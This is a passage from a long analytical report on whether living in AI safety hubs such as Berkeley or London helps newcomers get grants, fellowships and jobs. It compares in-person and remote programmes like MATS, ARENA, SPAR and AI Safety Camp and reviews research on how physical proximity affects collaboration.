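Coefficient Giving had similar trouble in late 2025, when it had only three grantmakers for technical safety, each responsible for more than $40 million. It said it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, and it expected to rely heavily on the grantmakers' own views of individual grants and research agendas. A grantmaker who has already discussed an agenda with a researcher over several lunches can assess the proposal faster than one who is new to the idea.

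Funders have sometimes sought out these connections. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* announced a 2023 funding round for which Lightcone selected about five evaluators for their reasoning ability and for "networks including applicants/references". An evaluator who knows the referee can more easily interpret a lukewarm reference or catch a fraud. But this favours applicants whose referees are in the evaluators' networks, and a professor in São Paulo is less likely to be in them than a researcher at Constellation.

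The Long-Term Future Fund also used references. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* lists the recipient's "very strong references" and several years of good work at 80,000 Hours among the reasons for a $60,000 grant for independent study. A manager answering questions under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* guessed that the fund explicitly calculated a project's value for only 5–20% of grants. For the rest, the managers presumably relied on their judgement of the plan and the person.

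Those managers were mostly part-timers who otherwise did research or ran organisations in the field. The departing head thought this gave them a better understanding of the work than full-time grantmakers could easily develop. It also meant they had many friends and colleagues among the applicants. One reader of the closure announcement expected many recipients of the remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the people distributing it, and thought this was inevitable in such a small field but worth acknowledging.

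Applicants don't always need to live near a grantmaker to know one. Coefficient Giving had about 20 staff in London in late 2025, including three on the technical safety team, so a researcher there may have been as likely to meet a grantmaker as a researcher in Berkeley was. Three of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first Lightcone Commons round lead or helped found organisations in Berkeley (MIRI and Lightcone), but several of the seven also write publicly, and many people they have never met know their views. An applicant elsewhere can publish work that such evaluators are likely to read, which takes longer than getting an introduction but gives them better evidence to judge.

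### Grants by location

No funder discussed here seems to have published a breakdown of its AI safety grants by the recipient's location. In 2023 a reader was still asking the Long-Term Future Fund for a breakdown by cause. The Transformative AI Fund plans quarterly reports with totals by cause and grant size, but has not mentioned location. Any claim that most grants go to Berkeley, or that funders spread their money fairly around the world, is therefore a guess.

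A researcher could roughly estimate where grants go by taking recipients from public lists and recording a city for each. EA Funds has a database of past grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025), and Manifund shows its projects online. This method would work fairly well for organisations with an office. Counting grants as well as dollars would also show whether a few large grants to Bay Area nonprofits hide a wider spread of small ones.

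Individuals would be harder to locate, and the answer matters most for them. Many research proposals on Manifund don't mention a country, though one project to provide cheap office space in Serbia does because the location is the point of the project. Some grantees also ask to stay out of public reports. Bergal and colleagues left out 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million of the $12.16 million paid in the period they covered. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, reports that 25 grantees asked for anonymity in the following 11 months and another 13 asked for no public report at all. If people in some countries have more reason to stay private, the public list would undercount them.

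Even a complete list of jobs and grants could mislead. A charity in California may receive the money for a researcher in Brazil, and a remote organisation may have a registered address where nobody works. A researcher might also win a grant while living in Warsaw and then move to London. A list compiled a year later would count this as a grant to London, although living there had nothing to do with winning it. A useful study would record both where applicants lived when they applied and where they did the work.

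Under the public rules, a person's country can matter, whatever their city. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can support charities in any country not considered adversarial to the United States. Its rules for companies are narrower, and companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia are the straightforward cases. It can't fund an independent researcher unless an established charity has agreed to receive the money on their behalf. This is probably easier to arrange in a country where such charities already work with AI safety researchers.

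Lightcone Commons accepts applications from anywhere, but Habryka warned that, in his experience, sending grants to Russia or India was close to impossible. An Indian reader replied that India restricts foreign donations but not payment for services, so a funder might hire a researcher under contract instead. Habryka thought this might be much easier and promised to look into it. For researchers in India, the form of payment may matter more than contacts in Berkeley.

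### A share is not a chance

The vacancy counts and a future list of grants would not be enough to estimate a person's chance of success in a given place, because that also depends on how many people apply. Employers rarely publish applicant numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. If 3,800 people applied for the 19 Bay Area jobs in the March count and 400 applied for the four in London, the chance per application would be 0.5% in the Bay Area and 1% in London, even though the Bay Area had almost five times as many jobs.

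Where applicants live matters separately from where the jobs are, because many people apply for Bay Area jobs from elsewhere and move if they get an offer. Suppose 760 of those 3,800 applicants already lived in the Bay Area and got nine of the jobs, while the other 3,040 got ten. Most of the jobs would have gone to people living elsewhere, but local applicants would have been more than three times as likely to get one (1.2% compared with 0.3%). Even then, the locals might have been better qualified on average, so the figures wouldn't show that moving had helped them.

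Known acceptance rates vary greatly. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted more than a third of its applicants in 2022 and early 2023, while GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 for its fellowships in 2025. The years and applicants were different, and interest in the field has grown since, so applicants can't count on a one-in-three chance of a grant now. Still, the size of the gap suggests that newcomers who apply only to famous programmes in the hubs may be missing better odds elsewhere.

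Funders could fill much of this gap without naming applicants. They know who applied and whom they rejected, and could ask where each applicant lived at the time. The Transformative AI Fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. If the fund published the number of applications and awards by region, applicants could see for the first time whether people outside the hubs apply less often or are rejected more often.

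## Mentorship in person and at a distance

Someone with no contacts in the field can get a mentor by applying to a fellowship. MATS and the Astra Fellowship expect most fellows to come to Berkeley or London, and ARENA, a course in technical skills, brings everyone to London. SPAR, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research and the BASE Fellowship do most of their work online. None of these programmes seems to have compared in-person participants with similar remote ones. The evidence on how the two formats compare comes mainly from surveys of former participants and from what organisers choose to do face to face.

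### MATS

MATS's next cohort will do research for 40 hours a week from 19 January to 10 April 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each fellow receives $1,600 a week, or $19,200 over the 12 weeks, plus travel, housing, an office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Most fellows have worked from Berkeley. Those who choose London usually want to be near their mentor or prefer living in Britain.

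MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and messages on Slack in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. If a mentor gives only the minimum, a fellow meets with them for 12 of 480 working hours. Video calls could replace those meetings fairly easily, but MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because much of what they gain comes from daily contact with one another and with other people in the field.

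MATS decides on remote places case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. Many mentors are open to the idea, especially when a fellow has family obligations. However, the MATS announcement for autumn 2026 offered remote places only to "exceptional candidates". Few people have had a remote place. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that five of that winter's 63 fellows took part entirely remotely.

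After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of six or twelve months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS prefers that fellows work from Berkeley, London or Washington during the extension, but they can work remotely if their mentor agrees. MATS arranges a stipend, housing and computing either way. Someone who can leave home for only three months can therefore do most of an extended fellowship from home.

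MATS is hard to get into. According to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, MATS made offers to about 5% of applicants in summer 2026, or about 120 offers for 2,210 completed applications. In winter 2023–24, it accepted 15% of 429 applicants.

Applicants to MATS in summer 2026 could get through the early stages from anywhere. MATS used a language model to reject clearly unsuitable applicants and score the rest. In the empirical track, research skills counted for half of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

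Mentors may know some of the applicants they rank. One mentor in winter 2023–24 knew at least one applicant and had to score everyone on a spreadsheet to avoid favouritism, which the mentor called "kind of a pain". But which mentor an applicant chooses may matter more than whether they know the mentor. Rocket and colleagues found that acceptance rates that winter ranged from 2.6% for one mentor to 33% for another.

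### Astra and ARENA

Constellation's Astra Fellowship is longer than MATS's main programme and more closely tied to one building. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* offers $8,400 a month, weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager, and a desk at Constellation in Berkeley. Fellows already based in Britain can work from LISA, and Constellation considers other remote arrangements "in rare cases". OpenAI's new safety fellowship also offers desks at Constellation but lets fellows work remotely, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*.

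Astra applicants need at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include one from its own network if they can. Someone who already spends time around the Berkeley offices can get such a reference more easily, so living near a hub can help a person get into the fellowship as well as benefit from it.

More than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists employers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute. It doesn't give the size of the cohort or explain how Constellation traced its members.

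ARENA has teaching assistants rather than mentors, but it asks participants directly about the value of being in the office. Its latest five-week course ran at LISA in May and June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications and took in 27 people, 26 of whom finished. It reports the number of offers as both 30 and 35. The figure of 35 fits better with the eight people who couldn't attend, and means about 6% of applicants got an offer.

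All 26 participants who finished answered the final survey. They rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average, and 21 gave it a ten. Many said they had learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. They complained about crowding at the office and a 40-minute commute, and several thought living closer would have helped the group get to know one another. When ARENA asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, though, 18 mentioned machine learning skills and 12 mentioned personal connections.

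Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety jobs to go to, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, which for two of them began because they were at ARENA or LISA. Two is a small number, but these cases are better evidence than the ratings because they involve specific openings that those people would probably have missed at home.

The participants also estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them almost ten weeks. This is weak evidence about remote teaching, because an online course can also have classmates and teaching assistants.

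### What MATS alumni gained

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about.

In the survey, more alumni rated their peers (82%) than mentorship (72%) as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. One alumnus said they had refined their ideas with other fellows in ways they "never could've" outside Berkeley. Another described getting to know the field as "an osmosis process" that happened through seminars, other people's mentors and conversations at parties. A third joined LISA because of MATS and met many more people there.

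People who had a bad time were probably less likely to reply, though at least one who did reply had left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community. Being there in person also didn't give everyone the contacts they needed, since 46% of respondents still wanted more connections to research collaborators. The published results don't separate people who came from people who stayed at home, so nobody can say how many remote fellows would have met a collaborator.

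MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. In 2026, MATS published online an unsigned analysis with counts of what they thought the program had done for them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
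| Other | 6 |

According to the text beneath these figures, connections and résumés dominate and alumni mention skills less often, but the table has skills first and connections third. There is a similar mistake on the same website about applicants' education. The share with only a bachelor's degree is rising according to the text but falling in the figures, so the tables are probably the safer guide. Alumni chose whether to answer, so those who are doing well and still in touch are probably over-represented.

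On these figures, a remote programme could also provide the main benefits. People can learn at home how to run experiments, and a published paper looks the same on a résumé wherever they wrote it. A mentor can write a reference from another continent. Professional connections, with 24 mentions, are the only benefit that people clearly gain mostly in person. But a fellow who picks up a skill by watching the person at the next desk would also count it as a skill, so the table may understate what the office contributed.

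### The extension, where almost half worked remotely

MATS's extension in spring 2024 came close to a fair comparison of locations. All 36 fellows had completed the main programme and won a place in the extension, then worked from different places for four months. MATS reports that 45% (about 16 people) worked at LISA in London, 11% (about four) at FAR.Labs in Berkeley and 45% (about 16) remotely.

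MATS didn't publish results by location. It surveyed fellows at the end of the program and again about five months later, but only 16 people answered the first survey, most of whom had been in London, and only 18 answered the second. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about how the remote fellows fared.

About 75% of the fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. If that covers the whole cohort, it means 27 people. Only 20 fellows had a place in one of the two offices, so even if all of them published, at least seven of the 16 remote fellows must have too. All 16 may have, so the remote fellows may have published at a much lower rate than the office fellows or a much higher one. Nobody in either group dropped out.

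Remote fellows mostly cited visas and personal reasons for working remotely. Some were already in the United States but preferred not to live in Berkeley. Not everyone who signed up for an office used it. In London, 58% of fellows worked at LISA regularly, 25% came less often and 17% came rarely or never.

Fellows who came in person could attend weekly talks, and MATS took the cohort to Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows discussed their projects with safety researchers. Fellows asked for more help connecting remote members with others, and MATS said it was considering ways to include them better. Remote fellows still had research managers, whose help mattered more during the extension because mentors usually gave less time.

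### Programmes that run online

SPAR, which the nonprofit Kairos runs, is the largest of the remote programmes by number of projects, with more than 130 in spring 2026. It pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of part-time research. Mentors commit two to ten hours a week, according to SPAR, though some divide that time among several people. A SPAR participant may well get more of a mentor's time than a MATS fellow does.

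SPAR's mentors are usually less senior than MATS's. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow, and it doesn't require previous mentoring experience. MATS's mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If a MATS fellow gets more out of the program than a SPAR participant does, the reason could be the mentor rather than working in person.

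AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams, each with a project lead. The 2026 edition ran online from January to April with 27 public projects. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* asked members to work ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings. AI Safety Camp says the previous edition received 405 applications for 32 projects. At about four people per project, perhaps three in ten applicants got a place, far better odds than at MATS.

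Apart Research starts with weekend hackathons that anyone can enter. It invites people with promising results to a four- to six-week stage called the Studio, and some of them go on to a four- to six-month fellowship. By November 2025, 5,000 people had taken part in 45 hackathons, and 105 had become fellows, according to Apart Research. This format suits people who can't leave a job to test whether they are good at safety research. Apart Research estimates that 30–40% of participants are mid-career technical professionals.

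The BASE Fellowship is for Black researchers and professionals. Its first cohort ran part time and remotely for 12 weeks from April 2026, according to Ogar (2025), in *Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship*. BASE planned four weeks of training and eight weeks of mentored research for 30 people, but the first cohort had 20 fellows. Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) announced a second cohort, also fully remote.

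The table sets the latest outcomes and costs of these programmes beside those of the in-person ones.

| Programme | Format | Latest published outcome | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | In person, 12 weeks full time | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security | Own figure, no response rate | $19,200 stipend, plus housing, travel and computing |
| Astra | In person, September to February, full time | Over 80% of first cohort work full time in AI safety | Own figure, no response rate | $8,400 a month stipend, plus other costs |
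| ARENA | In person, five weeks full time | Two of 26 entered a hiring process through being there | Survey of all 26 finishers | – |
| SPAR | Remote, three months part time | Papers, jobs and lasting collaborations, without totals | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp | Remote, three months part time | 8 of 101 plausibly changed career because of it | Career histories; a separate survey had a 10% response | $12,000–30,000 per new researcher |
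| Apart Research | Mostly remote, from a weekend to several months | 30 job placements; 22 peer-reviewed papers | Own count | About $5,000 per fellow |
| BASE | Remote, 12 weeks part time | None yet | – | About $11,700 per fellow in the original plan |

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 people from three online camps. After the camp, 21 of them published work on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Arb excluded those who had already done research in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

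The camp's organisers commissioned this assessment, and one of Arb's founders is a former participant. Even so, Arb asked a harder question than the other programmes do. MATS reports that 80% of its older alumni work in the field, but many of them would have done so anyway. When Arb asked something closer to MATS's question, 17 of 24 respondents (71%) from all the camps worked on AI safety or had side projects in it. Only four called the camp pivotal. The gap between 80% and 7.9% therefore comes mostly from asking different questions, and it doesn't show that in-person programmes work ten times as well.

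The costs are also hard to compare. Apart spends about $5,000 on each fellow, roughly a quarter of MATS's stipend alone, but it doesn't pay for housing and its fellows may have other jobs. Arb's figure is the cost per additional researcher, so it includes the cost of participants whose careers the camp didn't change. AI Safety Camp wants up to $126,000 for the basic costs of its next edition, which would be only $1,260 per person with about 100 participants.

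Apart doesn't say how many of its 30 placements were former fellows and how many had only entered a hackathon. SPAR lists the kinds of things past participants have achieved, but not how many achieved them. BASE hoped 60% of its fellows would move on to a job, an internship or another fellowship, but has not yet reported how many did. BASE Research's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* reports that BASE raised about $15,000 over 12 months, against a planned budget of $350,950.

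### What works at a distance

Regular supervision seems to work fairly well remotely. A mentor can read a draft, suggest an experiment and explain an odd result over a video call, and people in online programmes have later published papers and found jobs. According to Apart Research, Sami Jawhar joined the evaluations group METR largely because of a project from an Apart hackathon. Remote supervision is evidently good enough to start some careers, though this doesn't prove that it is as good as supervision in person.

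Mentors can also judge people they have never met in person. In winter 2023–24, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave 30 MATS applicants a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, then took ten of them into the main programme. This let him see how each person worked before anyone travelled to Berkeley. A remote mentor's reference can be as well informed as an in-person mentor's, although an employer may give it less weight if it has never heard of the mentor.

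Staying motivated is harder at home, but programmes have found ways to help. An ARENA participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than faster learning. Weekly online meetings gave Chris Leong, who led a project at AI Safety Camp, similar support, and he several times finished work that he would otherwise have put off. BASE names dropout as one of the main risks of its online ARENA course. All 16 remote fellows in MATS's extension stayed to the end, but they had funding and had already spent ten weeks in the main programme.

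Remote fellows miss out most on unplanned contact. They can book a call with a mentor, but can't overhear at dinner that another group is hiring. SPAR tries to make up for this with a Demo Day, where participants present their projects to AI safety organisations. The May 2025 Demo Day took place in a virtual meeting space and featured more than 40 projects (SPAR, 2025). It ran from 10 a.m. to 2.30 p.m. in California, ending at 3 a.m. in India.

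However, the figures on contacts don't show a large gap between in-person and online programmes. The median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 made five professional connections during the programme. The median respondent to Arb's survey had been in touch with five other members after AI Safety Camp. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the surveys asked different questions, only about a tenth of camp participants replied, and some of them had attended early camps that met in person. But it suggests that people who work in a small online team get to know one another. They are less likely to meet anyone outside it.

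Two of the remote programmes have decided to bring people together. BASE teaches the ARENA material online over 12 weekends and plans to add weekend sessions at FAR.Labs in February, so that learners have more time to work together and get direct help. Only people who live in or can get to the Bay Area will benefit. Apart now has a six-to-eight-week fellowship, listed for San Francisco and Berlin, in which researchers work together in person but have remote mentors, according to Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*. Apart evidently thinks it is more important for fellows to be with each other than with their mentors, which fits what MATS alumni said about their peers.

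People can also meet regularly without moving to a hub. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course in Australia with 14 in-person sessions. Participants paid a deposit of A$150 and got it back with an extra A$15 if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. Nineteen people finished. A course like this gives participants classmates nearby, but it can't introduce them to many employers if those employers are in California.

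One person who did both AI Safety Camp and MATS found the camp less useful, according to a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The commenter wasn't surprised, since MATS was full time as well as in person, but thought the camp was valuable because it was cheap and much easier to join. The extra hours alone could explain the difference, since a MATS fellow works 480 hours in 12 weeks, while a camp member who works ten hours a week for three months does about 130.

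Some people have started with a remote programme and gone to a hub later. Arb's eight career-changers include Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research in Berkeley, and Alex Mallen, who was at the research group EleutherAI when Arb wrote its assessment. The online camp plausibly got Mallen into the field, but Mallen's later job at Redwood came, by Mallen's account, through Constellation's visiting fellowship, which involved several months in a Berkeley office.

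## Whether moving causes the advantage

Careers like Alex Mallen's are what one would expect if living in a hub helps people find work, but also if capable researchers find work wherever they live and many of them happen to pass through Berkeley on the way. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how the same people would have fared if they had stayed at home.

### Who chooses to move

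A selection effect is a difference between two groups that comes from who joined each one, rather than from any effect of being in it. An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose 100 people want AI safety jobs, and where they live doesn't affect their chances of getting one. Forty are strong candidates with a 40% chance, and the other 60 are weaker candidates with a 5% chance. Thirty of the strong candidates and 12 of the weaker ones move to a hub.

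| | Strong | Weaker | Total | Expected jobs | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 30 | 12 | 42 | 12 + 0.6 = 12.6 | 30% |
| Stayers | 10 | 48 | 58 | 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 | 11% |

Movers are almost three times as likely as stayers to get a job, although moving did not change anyone's chances. The whole gap arises because 71% of movers are strong candidates, compared with 17% of stayers.

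In this example, 40% of strong candidates get jobs whether they move or stay, so anyone who knew which candidates were strong could see that moving made no difference to their chances. In real life, an outsider can compare people's degrees and publications, but not their persistence or how well they take criticism. Moving also takes savings, confidence and often a friend to stay with, all of which make a job search easier in any city.

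Moving can help even when there is also a selection effect. Suppose moving raises a strong candidate's chance of getting a job from 40% to 50% and still does nothing for a weaker one. Then 37% of movers get jobs, compared with the same 11% of stayers. The gap is 26 percentage points, but moving raised the movers' chances by only about seven points on average. Attributing the whole gap to the hub would overestimate its benefit more than threefold.

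Selection could also make any benefit of moving look smaller than it is. A researcher with a strong record can stay in Sheffield because employers will hire them remotely, while someone who hasn't found work at home may try Berkeley as a last resort. This is probably less common among newcomers, who rarely have the record to get a remote job. Competitive fellowships such as MATS and GovAI's also select among newcomers.

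### Moving because of an offer

Many people move to a hub because they have already found work there, which is reverse causation. In another hypothetical group of 100 applicants, everyone lives far from any hub. Fifteen get job offers in a hub and move to take them. Five more move without an offer, and one of them finds a job. Of the 80 who stay, four find remote work.

A year later, 16 of the 20 people living in the hub have AI safety jobs (80%), compared with four of the 80 living elsewhere (5%). For someone thinking of moving without an offer, the relevant group is the five people who did the same, only one of whom found work, rather than all 20 hub residents.

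People often get a job first and then move. Vaniver moved for a job at MIRI, and six ARENA participants already had job offers when they arrived. If a survey recorded only where people live and whether they have a job, all of them would count as evidence that moving helps. Recording where each person lived when they applied would reduce this problem but not remove it, because some people move when an employer has hinted at an offer but not yet made one.

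Researchers in other fields have reduced both problems by studying cases where a lottery, waiting list or pandemic changed who was near whom.

### Feedback from the next desk

Of the jobs in these studies, software engineering is the most like technical AI safety research. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) studies engineers at the headquarters of a large American online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building. Others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because no desk near the team was free when someone joined.

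In 2020 the retailer's offices closed and everyone worked from home. If sitting together had been getting engineers more help, teams that had sat together should have lost more of it than split teams. The data covered 1,055 engineers and about 174,000 comments from colleagues on their code. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments than those on split teams. After the closure, the gap shrank to 7.1%. Allowing for lasting differences between individual engineers, Emanuel and colleagues estimated that sitting together increased feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half extra comments on each piece of code.

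Comments from people on other teams showed no such change. This makes it less likely that the teams that sat together simply had projects that needed more discussion before the pandemic. Useful comments fell slightly more than the rest.

Young engineers, new hires and women lost the most feedback. Women who had sat with their teams lost 3.7 more comments per piece of code than women on split teams, while the difference for men was about one. Women also asked fewer people for feedback once they couldn't ask in person. Among engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm, sitting together made no detectable difference.

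Engineers seem to have learned from the feedback. During the closure, those who had sat with their teams wrote better code than those who hadn't, even though everyone was now getting similar amounts of feedback. When the retailer later required three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates all worked at headquarters introduced serious bugs 1.4 percentage points less often than engineers with distant teammates. This is a large difference, since such bugs occurred in 3.5% of code changes.

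Senior engineers who sat with their teams had less time for their own work. They made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the main codebase, where the typical engineer made about two. A senior researcher who shares a Berkeley office with fellows may similarly get less of their own research done.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned the teams at random, and the pandemic changed much more than where people sat. The checks on other teams' comments help, but can't rule out every other explanation. The feedback data also come from 2019 and 2020, before engineers could get a competent code review from an AI model, so a newcomer working alone today probably misses out on less.

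### Meeting a collaborator

Harvard Medical School ran something closer to a true experiment in 2012, when it offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new uses of medical imaging. Researchers who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.

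The researchers then counted how many pairs applied for a grant together. Of the pairs who had been in different rooms on the same evening, 0.16% did, compared with 0.28% of those who had been in the same room. Spending an hour and a half in the same room therefore raised the rate by 75%, but very few pairs applied together in either case.

This also makes the estimate fragile. Only 19 pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so by chance, so the result depends on roughly eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 112%, but their simplest estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Two-thirds of applications included only one attendee, so most people chose partners from outside the event.

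All the participants already worked for Harvard or its hospitals, mostly within a few miles of one another, and an online directory listed their research, but they still didn't find all the partners they might have wanted. The equivalent in AI safety would be comparing pairs of Berkeley residents who meet at an event with pairs who don't. The study therefore supports running well-organised events more than it supports moving.

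Some of these meetings may have had lasting results. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the Harvard participants' publications for six years and estimated that pairs who had met wrote 1.2 more papers together if they shared some interests, but about one fewer if they worked in the same field. These effects are surprisingly large, given that any two members of the medical school's faculty had only a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year, so the pattern is more believable than the size. People from the same field also cited each other less after meeting, perhaps because they saw each other as rivals. So an interpretability researcher might gain more from sitting next to someone who works on evaluations than next to another interpretability researcher.

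A longer programme for less established scientists did not do clearly better. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested week-long "Innovation Labs" for early-career medical researchers. The labs quickly produced new teams, and participants reported submitting more grant proposals than the control group. But the labs had no visible effect on the main outcomes, the size of participants' collaboration networks and their readiness to collaborate. The participants were already keen to collaborate, so there may have been little room for improvement. Applicants to AI safety fellowships are likely to be keen too.

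Sharing a building for months gives people many more chances to meet than one evening does. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 start-ups that rented rooms in a large American coworking space between 2014 and 2017. When a room became free, the managers gave it to a start-up from a waiting list, so tenants had little choice of neighbours. The researchers measured the walking distance between each pair of rooms on the same floor and tracked which tools each start-up used to build its website.

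A start-up within 20 metres of another was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool that its neighbour already used. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors, except for pairs 21 to 30 metres apart whose route to each other passed a kitchen or another common area. Proximity mattered most for start-ups that had little in common, which fits the longer-term findings from Harvard.

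The waiting list gave priority to technology companies and local firms, so the room assignments were not fully random. They were probably close enough, because neighbouring start-ups were no more alike than distant ones on the characteristics that Roche and colleagues checked. A bigger limitation is that copying a neighbour's analytics software, though it shows that a founder has learned something, is very different from getting a job or a grant.

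### Teams in different cities

In the largest study, Lin and colleagues compared teams by the distance between their members' cities rather than their desks. They counted a paper as a breakthrough if later researchers tended to cite it without also citing the work it built on. By this measure, 28% of papers from teams in a single city were breakthroughs, compared with 22% from teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

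Most of that gap disappears once Lin and colleagues account for field, period, team size, experience and the individual scientists involved, which leaves shares of 20.4% and 19.5%. A difference of less than one percentage point could matter to a funder supporting thousands of projects, but it matters little to a researcher choosing where to live. The scientists also weren't assigned to cities or partners, so they may have chosen distant colleagues for projects that already had a clear plan.

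The findings about how teams divide the work are more relevant to newcomers. In a smaller set of about 90,000 papers that listed each author's contribution, the same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% of the time in remote ones. When two authors had similar numbers of citations, they were about as likely to conceive the research together remotely (33%) as locally (34%). When one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other, the remote figure fell to 23%, while the local figure hardly changed. A junior researcher who joins a famous scientist's project from another city therefore seems more likely to run experiments than to help decide which ones to run. But famous scientists may also turn to junior researchers in other cities when they need someone to run experiments.

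It is unclear whether the penalty for distance still exists. Lin and colleagues found it in every period they studied. Chen, Frey and Presidente had examined the same question in *Disrupting Science* (2022). A VoxEU column on the subject, also titled *Disrupting science*, reports that remote collaboration reduced breakthroughs until about 2010 but then began to increase them, probably because the technology had improved. Frey also worked on the Lin paper, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups.

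More recent data don't settle whether moving causes the advantage. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.6 million preprints by 1.2 million authors. From 2021 to the end of 2023, distance had less and less influence on who wrote papers together. Over roughly the same period, papers unrelated to COVID-19 began to receive fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues suspect that the loss of chance meetings made the research worse.

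But the study compared papers from before and after the pandemic, so anything else that changed after 2020 could explain the fall. The suspicion that working at a distance harms research also fits poorly with the older data, in which papers by widely scattered teams received more citations on average than papers by local ones. The study is stronger evidence that scientists can now find and keep distant collaborators than that doing so makes their work worse.

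### From better work to a better job

Only the study of the retailer's engineers provides much evidence about hiring. While the offices were closed, 1.2% of the engineers who had sat with their teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. By the end of the closure, other employers had hired away almost a quarter of the first group and a sixth of the second. The difference in the monthly rates was only just statistically significant, but it was largest for young engineers and women, who had also gained the most feedback from sitting with their teams.

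The engineers in both groups worked at the same headquarters, and all of them were working from home when they left, so living nearer to the new employers can't explain the difference. Emanuel and colleagues think the engineers who had sat together were more attractive to employers because they had learned more. They might also have had closer ties to former teammates, who could recommend them. If the first explanation holds for AI safety, someone could learn in London for a year and keep the benefit after going home to Lisbon. If recommendations explain the difference, the benefit would last only as long as the contacts did.

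The findings on pay are less encouraging. In the 2023 summary of their paper, Emanuel and colleagues reported that sitting near teammates held back pay rises at first but increased them in the long run. In the 2026 version, total pay was similar for both kinds of team before and after the closure. People who stayed at the firm apparently were not paid more for what they had learned.

The retailer also hired a smaller share of young engineers during the closure, when less than a third of the engineers it hired were under 29, compared with more than half before the closure and after the reopening. Across the United States, unemployment among graduates under 29 in jobs that people can do remotely rose by 0.88 percentage points between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while older graduates in the same jobs did slightly better than before. Emanuel and colleagues caution that generative AI and other changes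 may have contributed to the national figures.

An employer that can't easily train people remotely has good reason to hire people who don't need training. This would help explain why remote jobs in AI safety so often ask for experience. It also suggests that, among people who won't move, newcomers have a harder time finding a job than experienced researchers.

In the coworking study, start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours were also the most likely to raise early funding, but only if they attended the building's weekly lunches. The managers decided where the start-ups sat, but the start-ups chose whether to attend the lunches. Founders who enjoy meeting strangers may also be good at persuading investors, so the selection problem applies fully to this result.

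### How far the findings carry over

The four main studies use very different meanings of "near".

| Study | Near | Far | What they measured | Closest comparison in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues | Same building as the whole team | Ten minutes' walk or more | Feedback, code, departures for better jobs | A fellow in their team's office and one in another office across town |
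| Roche and colleagues | Within 20 metres | Elsewhere in the building | Website tools copied from neighbours | Two organisations next to each other at LISA and two at opposite ends |
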